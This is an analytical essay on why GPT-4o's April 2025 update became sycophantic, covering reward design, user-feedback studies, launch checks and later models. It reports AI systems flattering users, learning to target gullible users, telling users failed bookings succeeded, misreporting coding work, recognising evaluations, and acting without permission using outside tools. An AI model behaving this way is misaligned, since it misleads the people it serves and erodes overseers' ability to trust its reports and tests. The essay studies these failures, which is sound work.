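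People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues call this an "ending bias" and say that it reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The comparison is loose, since wishing someone good night is much milder than praising a decision to stop taking medication. But the heart reward also produced farewells, so two projects at the same company found the same flaw, one in thumbs-up clicks and the other in hearts.

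The team still used predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversation to help choose among several candidate answers, then trained the model to imitate the chosen ones. This method also rewards user approval, but optimizes for it less strongly.

At least one unwanted habit grew without being rewarded. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who finds a bad habit after reinforcement learning therefore can't assume that the reward favoured it.

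### Simulated users who are easy to please

Researchers had warned about rewarding models for user approval before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of the model, rated them and trained it on the results.

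The study used four settings in which a bad answer could get a good rating. In the first, the user wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use. In the second, the user was undecided about doing something harmful and rated later messages more highly after going ahead with it. In the third, the user asked political questions that revealed a strong opinion. In the fourth, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error.

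The safety-trained model behaved well in nearly all cases at the start. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage the harmful habits, leave out the risks of harmful actions and agree with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

In a further experiment, users sought support for a harmful habit, but only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. The researchers gave these users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Any cue that separated the two groups would have had the same effect, whether or not it suggested gullibility.

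Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the failed booking and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change after training, and they detected none of the harm when only 2% of users were susceptible.

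These results show what can happen, but they give little indication of how often it does. Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful answers would be rewarded, and they concede that one of the settings is unrealistic. They also trained the model mainly to raise user ratings, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined user feedback with other rewards. Williams and colleagues respond that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority of real ones, because a model can learn to single out that minority.

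HH flattered people so widely that they noticed within days, so it does not look like a case of targeting. The experiment is more relevant to failures that are harder to notice. Williams and colleagues also suggested that a chatbot could use cues from its memory to treat one user differently, and OpenAI's April update combined a user-feedback reward with changes to memory.

### Whether people really prefer flattering answers

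User ratings encourage sycophancy only if people rate sycophantic answers more highly, and studies disagree about how general this is.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward model and human judges favored sycophantic answers. For each misconception, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with it, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human judges also usually chose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

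The researchers used a reward model to help pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so the answers were unusually strong. The human judges did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Their errors therefore show that a persuasive falsehood can fool people. This is a different weakness from enjoying agreement, though someone clicking thumbs-up in ChatGPT may have both.

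Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people with a personal stake in a conflict. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

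In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their willingness to apologise or make amends was 10% lower than with the other chatbot. It is hard to know whether this was always a bad result, because nobody independently checked who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. But the imagined disputes did have an outside verdict, and the sycophantic replies, which people rated more highly, left their views further from it.

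*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

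Other results suggest that people dislike coldness more than they like flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday topics with chatbots that had different personas. They rated an objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But an ordinary baseline chatbot scored about as well as the sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust, so extra flattery didn't measurably improve ratings. The baseline may already have been fairly flattering. Participants exchanged about as many messages with each persona.

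People may not notice sycophancy at all in practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which endorsed their misconceptions. They did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they detected no difference. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small preference. If the finding holds, thumbs-up clicks would neither reward nor penalise sycophancy in such tasks, so some other reward would have to penalise it.

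The preference thus appears strongest when people talk about themselves, and weaker or absent when they want a problem solved. Meta's heart reward also had its largest effect in conversations where people talked about themselves. A single reward built from everyone's clicks combines these situations, so a developer who looks only at the average could miss a strong pull towards flattery in personal conversations.

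The target reading requires the preference to last, and none of these experiments shows that it does. Cheng's participants said they would return, but the study did not check whether they did. The 500 people chose after short conversations.

### The objection that models are sycophantic already

Several studies suggest that much of models' sycophancy is present before they are trained on user approval, so approval may not be the only cause.

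Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They examined three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. They tested each copy for three behaviors: abandoning a correct answer when the user argues, adopting the user's stated opinions, and validating users and accepting their framing. The test for the third, *ELEPHANT*, comes closest to measuring what went wrong with GPT-4o.

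The three models' average *ELEPHANT* score rose from 47% for the base models to 78% after supervised fine-tuning and 79% after preference training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the supervised model was at least 92% as sycophantic as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

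Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of examples may matter more than users' preferences.

That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Developers often train on supervised examples written by other chatbots, so sycophancy that appears at this stage may come from an earlier model's training on human approval. *ELEPHANT* also counts appropriate comfort as validation, so part of the rise from 47% to 78% may come from a text predictor learning to be polite.

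In the same study, OLMo 3 went through a reinforcement learning stage after preference training that rewarded answers a program could check. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during this stage, even though nobody's approval counted toward the reward. This increase was larger than preference training caused in any of the nine comparisons, and the study's scores alone do not explain it.

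Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the disagreement arises partly because researchers measure two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, and in some prompts someone claimed that a wrong answer was correct. Whether a model switches to that answer depends on how far the claim moves it and how firmly it preferred its own answer, so the researchers measured the two separately.

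Every base model gave some weight to such claims, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's, so this deference comes from pretraining. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every model with later training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident in them.

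This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that models became less likely to abandon correct answers after supervised fine-tuning. Both teams tested Tülu 3, so the choice of model can't fully explain the discrepancy, but their tests differed. One team sent a bare objection, while the other sent increasingly elaborate rebuttals, ending with citations. A base model may ignore an objection that contains no argument but still copy a detailed falsehood from its prompt.

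There is some evidence that reinforcement learning adds sycophancy, but it is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and two forms of it increased during that stage, praising arguments that the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes. They pointed out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during training, which did not happen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. They had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

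The mathematical account by Shapira and colleagues allows for all these outcomes, since it predicts that reinforcement learning should increase sycophancy only where the highest-scoring answers are disproportionately sycophantic. The open models in these comparisons learned from curated preference data, not from clicks by people judging replies to their own messages. Their results are good evidence against the general claim that human feedback makes honest models sycophantic, but much weaker evidence about a reward like OpenAI's. Meta's experiment shows that even a modest weight on users' reactions can noticeably change a model's manner.

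For GPT-4o, the objection is most relevant to GG, the earlier version that OpenAI restored, because supervised examples could partly explain why it was already too flattering. They explain the sudden change from GG to HH less well, unless the fresher data in the April update contained more flattering examples.

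## Why evaluations, user tests and staged release did not stop the update

The update (HH) went through four kinds of check before launch, and OpenAI monitored it for two days afterwards. Only hands-on testing produced a warning in time, and the company released the model anyway. In its second post, OpenAI describes the checks and their results in general terms, without scores.

| Check | What it measured | Result for HH | Why it could miss sycophancy |
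|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | None was designed to measure it |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Slightly off, with some concern about tone and style | It relied on judgement, and testers could only advise |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates | They looked for harmful requests more than harmful agreement |
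| Small A/B tests | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it | Users may like sycophancy |
| Full release with monitoring | Early usage, internal signals, user feedback | Clearly unacceptable by Sunday 27 April | It depended on people noticing and complaining |

### Checks that looked elsewhere

OpenAI uses offline evaluations to estimate how useful a model will be. Those with good results included the tests of behaviour. The company was already researching related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made this work part of the launch process.

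A general score for personality may even reward flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots separately on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with positive perceptions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with negative ones. A judge could therefore prefer a sycophantic model that is enthusiastic but not obsequious. OpenAI has not explained how it scores personality, so it is unclear whether this happened with HH.

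Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. The model's error was to praise a user who announced that he was stopping his medication, and he had not asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI's checks on suicide and health come closer to this case, but a model that gives sound advice when someone asks whether to stop a medicine may still congratulate someone who has already decided. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, for frontier models and risky new products, and its account mentions no red teaming for this update.

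Hands-on testing came closest to measuring the true objective. The testers know the Model Spec well, and their job is to judge whether a model follows it. OpenAI lists this check before the A/B tests, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the vibe check on HH came after the A/B tests. If their order is right, HH was already the favourite when the testers objected.

### An A/B test that partly repeated the training reward

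OpenAI says it launched HH because of positive signals from users who had tried it. Some of those signals were thumbs-up clicks counted in the A/B test, but training had already rewarded responses likely to earn a thumbs-up. A higher count would therefore show that the training had worked, but not that the reward was a good one.

The test was still worth running because it could expose a reward model that predicts clicks badly. Real users won't click on answers just because they score well on the reward model, and a live test exposed the failed version of Meta's character chatbots this way. But when a reward model predicts clicks well, as Meta's heart model did with a correlation of 0.95, counting the same kind of click in a live test adds little information.

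The A/B test also recorded side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that either was part of the reward. But they are not fully independent of the reward, because they come from the same kind of people reacting to the same kind of conversation. Return visits are the most informative of the three measures, because fewer people would have come back if the flattery had started to annoy them after a day or two. More people came back, but OpenAI has not said how long the test ran.

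Averages can also hide harm. Suppose, in an invented case, that a new model raises approval by 2 percentage points in the 95% of conversations where flattery is harmless, and lowers it by 10 points in the 5% where flattery does harm. The average change is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4 points

so the new model wins. Approval in the harmed group would have to fall by 38 points before the average stopped rising.

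A company could find such a drop by splitting the results, for instance by topic, but only if the harmed users already know when they click that the flattery has harmed them. If they enjoy it as much as everyone else, approval rises by 2 points in both groups, and no split will reveal the harm.

There is some evidence that harmed users do click thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions against their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The harm in these conversations was potential, not confirmed, and people who submit ratings may not be typical.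 But the study also found users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, and a click made at the time can't record that regret.

Severe cases are also too rare to affect an average. The most common kind, a severe distortion of the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A test with a million conversations would contain fewer than a thousand such cases, and if users rated one conversation in a hundred, fewer than ten of them would be rated.

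Testing on live users can still be useful. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail, but it could have added some. Trained raters or a rubric judge could have scored a sample of the same conversations for flattery, giving OpenAI evidence that did not depend on whether users enjoyed the responses. The Claude study suggests that a company can do this on a large scale while protecting users' privacy.

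### Why favourable numbers won

OpenAI describes its decision as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and nearly all of them favoured HH. He argues that researchers tend to trust numbers over gut feelings because they are trained to improve measurable scores. With so many numbers, they can easily believe that nothing important is missing.

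He also sympathises with the people who had to decide, because slightly strange models are common and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. Many staff at leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they may not see what an ordinary user sees.

The launch process also gave more weight to quantitative results. OpenAI had no rule that a problem with the model's personality could stop a release the way a safety problem could. It admits that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks.

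The A/B result should have given little reassurance, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in ten candidate models is seriously sycophantic. Sound candidates win 80% of their A/B tests, and sycophantic ones win 90% because people like flattery. Suppose also that testers say 15% of sound candidates and 60% of sycophantic ones feel off.

| What the company knows | Chance that the candidate is sycophantic |
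|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It won the A/B test | 11% |
| It won the A/B test and testers say it feels off | 33% |

On these numbers, winning the A/B test slightly raises the risk that the model is sycophantic, and the testers' complaint triples that risk. Launching would make sense only if releasing a sycophantic model did less than twice the damage of holding back a sound one.

The result depends heavily on how often testers complain about sound models. If they complained about 50% of them instead of 15%, the result would be only 13%, and the company could reasonably launch.

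### Whether testers' judgement should block a launch

One argument for letting testers block a launch is that their judgement was the only pre-launch evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on a test designed for some other purpose. OpenAI says it had always given this kind of weight to red teaming and high-level safety checks, which also rely on people interacting with a model. Waiting would also have done little harm, because an earlier version was already running and users would only have gone without the improvements for a while. Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. Bezos says this is usually because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

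In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025) accepts that experts may notice subtle changes that benchmarks miss, but doubts that their judgements of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about how risky an update is. People's sense of what is appropriate is partly personal taste, and it changes as they learn what models can do. She adds that changes in tone are harder to assess in advance than dangerous information, and that the mistake is easier to see in hindsight.

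The warning about HH is famous because it proved right, so it is easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about HH were weak evidence of a problem. Lambert also asks whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most purposes, and bad only for personal reflection and debate. In that case, a veto would have deprived many users of an improvement.

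Testers can also miss a problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team had spent years turning ChatGPT from a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend. People who have worked towards warmth may be slow to notice moderate flattery, so their objections to a flattering model deserve extra weight, but a lack of objections is less reassuring. OpenAI released GG, the March version that was also too flattering, and no published account mentions objections from the team.

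Individual experts vary widely in how they judge sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 described behaviours were. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a panel of ten would reach about 0.69. OpenAI's testers may agree more than these experts did, because they share a written standard and judge conversations instead of short descriptions. Even so, a company should trust a panel whose members score the same conversations separately much more than it trusts one person's unease.

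OpenAI could have delayed the launch until it knew what the testers were reacting to, though a rule that any uneasy tester can stop a release would probably be too strict. If three employees' account of the Slack channel is correct, the team had already named the problem. OpenAI could have run a few hundred personal questions and bad business plans through HH and GG, and asked people who did not know which model was which to score the praise in the answers. This would have taken days and given OpenAI a measurement of what had been a vague impression.

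### Whether a sycophancy test would have caught it

Writing a test for sycophancy was not difficult. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none in use. OpenAI was already working on its own, and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025), published on 30 April, two days after the rollback began, presented a homemade test of whether models validate obviously irrational beliefs. Its quick publication shows that a rough test takes little time to write, though not that such a test is accurate.

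It is less certain that the test OpenAI chose would have caught HH. Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, also asked whether it would have. That depends largely on what kind of sycophancy the test measured.

Early tests, including Anthropic's, mostly measured agreement with positions the user had stated. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that 44 covered open agreement with a factual or logical error, while only 12 covered open praise and 11 covered endorsing the user's emotions (a paper could count in more than one group). They also note that the sycophancy section of the February 2025 Model Spec centred on users' positions. A team that based its test on that section or on the most common research methods might have checked only whether HH gave in to false claims, and missed its praise and validation.

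Better templates for a sycophancy test existed before the update. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured whether chatbots gave more favourable feedback on a text when the user liked it, which is close to the business-plan case. But *ELEPHANT* appeared only after the rollback, and its introduction criticises earlier work for measuring only direct agreement with stated beliefs.

Later research shows that the results of a sycophancy test can depend heavily on the questions chosen. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with their reasoning modes switched off. In each conversation, the user asked a question and then pushed a particular answer three times. By the end, the models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles and 77.0% of those about personal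 choices.

The kind of task explained far more of the variation than the AI model did. Removing the kind of task from the statistical model reduced the measure of fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for removing the AI model family and 0.009 for removing the style of pressure. The AI models tested were from 2026, so the exact rates don't apply to HH, and endorsing a personal choice may be reasonable. But the results suggest that almost any recent model can look safe on a factual test and still endorse whatever personal choices users make.

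A model's ranking can even reverse from one test to another. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranked Gemini as the least. They attribute this to the tests measuring different behaviours, in which case both rankings could be right.

*Syco-bench* shows the same problem within one benchmark. Its four tests measure whether a model

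- sides with the user against a friend,
- changes its position to match the user's,
- prefers an idea because it is the user's,
- plays along with delusions.

The scores are only weakly related across models. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) puts the correlations below 0.3, so one score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in another. According to the benchmark's website, the tests may measure separate aspects of sycophancy, or some may not measure it well.

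A test that targets the right behaviour can still measure it unreliably. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when users phrase a statement as a question. It also reports a concern that researchers typically rely on automated judges without checking them against people's perceptions. BlueDot's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* examined the part of *ELEPHANT* that rewrites posts about a conflict from the other person's side to see whether the model supports whoever is speaking. Important details were missing from 52% of the rewrites, and using only the accurate ones lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points.

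These problems matter less for a launch decision than for an absolute score, because OpenAI needed to know whether HH was more sycophantic than the model it would replace. If it had given both models the same prompts and used the same judge, many of the errors would have affected both scores and largely cancelled out. The difference was big enough for the public to notice within days, so a test of praise and validation would probably have shown it, though HH might well have passed a test of factual agreement.

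Comparing HH only with GG would also have been a problem. GG was itself too flattering, so a candidate only slightly better would have passed. OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit as well, which is hard to set because the measures give different results.

OpenAI would also have had to act on a bad result. It had already overruled its testers, and it might have dismissed one poor score among hundreds of good ones too. But Lambert's account of how researchers think suggests that they would have taken a score more seriously than a tester's feeling.

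This considerably supports the error reading, because OpenAI lacked an easy test for sycophancy that would probably have caught the problem. But the need for that test is obvious only in hindsight. Hullman compares the process to whack-a-mole, since each new kind of feedback in training may require developers to recheck all of the model's behaviour. The overlap between the click reward and the A/B test is a more general weakness than the missing test, because it could hide any fault that users enjoy.

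### What the full release detected

Within three days of starting the release, OpenAI recognised that HH was unacceptable. The company argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its evaluations miss. This is partly right, because no set of prompts covers everything that people ask a chatbot. For a minor fault, a quick reversal may also be better than weeks of extra testing.

Staged release is supposed to find a serious fault while few people are exposed to it. The small stage here was the A/B test, which HH passed. OpenAI then expanded the release from a small share of users to everyone in two days. The company reported 500 million weekly users at the time.

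Public complaints reveal a problem mainly when a model has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose one user in 100,000 finds a reply absurd enough to post online. Among 500 million users, that produces 5,000 posts. An A/B test with 500,000 people would produce five, probably from people who do not know they have a different model and take the reply for a quirk. Detecting HH's problem through complaints therefore required the wide exposure that staged release is meant to prevent.

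With so many users, even a few days of exposure can matter. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. If ChatGPT's users resemble the population, 25 to 75 million of its weekly users are prone to such thinking. Most of them probably came to no harm from HH, but with this many vulnerable users, a fault that affects a tiny share of conversations can still be serious.

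OpenAI was also poorly equipped to notice harm that nobody complained about. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It had learned about the puzzling conversations in March from users' emails to its leaders, not from monitoring. The sycophantic GG then remained in use without a comparable outcry.

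The quick detection is good evidence that OpenAI could reverse a release and that the public would notice crude flattery, but it counts against staged release as OpenAI practised it in April 2025. If OpenAI had released HH to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, checking clicks and usage each time, HH would probably have passed every stage for the same reason it won the first test. More stages would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured something other than approval, or waited long enough for people to regret advice they had liked.

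## Whether later models and launch decisions show the fault corrected

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it tests and launches models. It committed itself to

1. treating faults of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
2. adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improving its offline evaluations and A/B tests in general;
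3. giving hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
4. letting volunteers try some new models in an "alpha" phase before release;
5. checking more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec;
6. announcing even small updates and explaining their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to let users adjust ChatGPT's personality.

None of these promises ruled out using clicks as a reward, so keeping them all would not show that OpenAI could train a model on user approval without making it sycophantic.

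### OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, OpenAI trained the new models directly against sycophancy. It scored their responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, then used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI does not say who or what did the scoring. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply, so the scorer was probably another model, perhaps one that graded responses against a rubric.

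| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in live sycophancy, free users | baseline | −69% | not reported |
| Change in live sycophancy, paid users | baseline | −75% | not reported |

Gpt-5-main is the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it answers. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response. For the live measurement, OpenAI randomly sampled responses from early A/B tests and estimated how many were sycophantic.

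The live result is the more persuasive of the two. In April, OpenAI's A/B tests recorded whether users liked HH, but nobody scored those conversations for flattery. Four months later, the company was scoring live conversations for it. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, which was GG or a successor, rather than with the withdrawn HH. GPT-5 was therefore apparently much less sycophantic than the model OpenAI restored in April, which is the best evidence that the fault was correctable.

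These results are still preliminary, and OpenAI is reporting on its own product. OpenAI gave no starting rate for the live measurement, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. If the same scorer supplied both the training reward and the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned what that scorer labels as sycophancy. OpenAI checked its automated hallucination grader against human reviewers and found 75% agreement, but it describes no such check for sycophancy. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so without an ablation we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

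OpenAI does not mention clicks in its account of this training. User approval did shape one part of GPT-5, the router that decides which model answers a message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. The router only chooses between models, so it can't make either of them more flattering. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the models themselves learned from clicks, so the fall in sycophancy does not show whether a model can learn from user approval and remain frank.

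The August results also left out a related problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that improved how the default model responds to people in distress. The company says the update cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, which means the model had been giving roughly three to five times as many before. Failing to recognise distress or respond to it with care is a different fault from flattery, but it affects some of the people flattery can hurt most.

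### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6

By September 2026 OpenAI was testing for a much wider range of bad behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its replies. The test counts how many of the model's messages comply with OpenAI's policies, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

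Other tests measured deception. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

The card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment include no score for sycophancy. A model can avoid encouraging dependence and still praise a hopeless business plan, and a model that reports honestly on its code may be less honest about the user's poetry. These results therefore can't show whether sycophancy rose or fell after GPT-5.

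One of the tests uses feedback in a safer way. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether Astra made the same mistake. Users identify the difficult cases, but the score depends on accuracy, so the model can't raise it by pleasing them.

All such tests are becoming harder to interpret because models often detect them. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, tested Astra in scenarios meant to provoke deception or sabotage. Astra showed this awareness so often that Apollo did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. Neither exercise tested for sycophancy, but Adler had warned in 2025 that training might only teach a model not to flatter when the flattery would be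 obvious. That warning is harder to dismiss if models can often detect a test. A sample of ordinary conversations, such as OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives a model fewer clues that it is being evaluated.

News reports in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting new effort into making ChatGPT less flattering are not evidence of progress that year. PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article of 11 October, cites the technology site Digital Trends as its source. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), in Ukrainian, relayed the Hungarian report three days later. Neither cites a new OpenAI announcement, and all their figures match the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. Both also say that 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were flattering, but OpenAI described the original figure, 0.145, as a score for the level of sycophancy.

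OpenAI revised its Model Spec at the end of that month. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people where they most need its abilities. The passage also says the model should consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think again. This describes the true objective more precisely than a ban on flattery does. But the earlier Model Spec already ruled out flattery when OpenAI released HH, so a better-written standard is weak evidence of better behaviour. Mowshowitz found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

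### Anthropic's measurements of Claude

Anthropic had built a sycophancy test by 2022, but in 2026 it still found sycophancy in many personal conversations with Claude. Its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

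Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The study's criteria for sycophancy include undeserved praise, so it measures something closer to GPT-4o's failure than a test of factual agreement would.

The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. People who feel that a dead parent is nearby are usually not asking whether there is an afterlife, and a classifier that checks for pushback might label tact as sycophancy. The figure for relationships is more worrying, because Claude typically gets only one side of a dispute, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who hear only support become less willing to make amends.

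The quoted results describe Claude at one time, so they don't show whether its sycophancy was increasing or decreasing. They also don't link the behaviour to a training reward. They are good evidence that sycophancy persists in models from a company that has studied it for years, but weaker evidence that reward exploitation causes it.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had promised to let behaviour block a launch, and in September 2026 it reportedly did so. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company cancelled the model's planned October release because its behaviour had become worse. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that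 might be unsafe.

The model had improved in another respect, becoming less lazy about its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and getting it to persist through obstacles.

Deception was on the list of faults that OpenAI said in May 2025 would block a launch, so the company kept its promise in at least this case. It had released HH in April 2025 with real gains and a worse character, but in September 2026 it did not release another such model. OpenAI had also begun to require alignment tests before its staff could use Astra models widely, although it did so because of the models' hacking abilities and an earlier security incident.

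The cancellation is much weaker evidence about sycophancy, which Pearl does not mention. A coding assistant that lies about its work or acts without permission can damage a customer's files, and the customer will be angry on finding out, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. But flattery can be good for business, at least for a while, as HH's test results suggested.

The hardest decision OpenAI promised to make differently is whether to launch a model that users like and expert testers do not. Pearl gives no A/B results for GPT-6.1 Astra and does not say whether automated tests or people found its faults, so the case can't show that OpenAI would now stop another model like HH.

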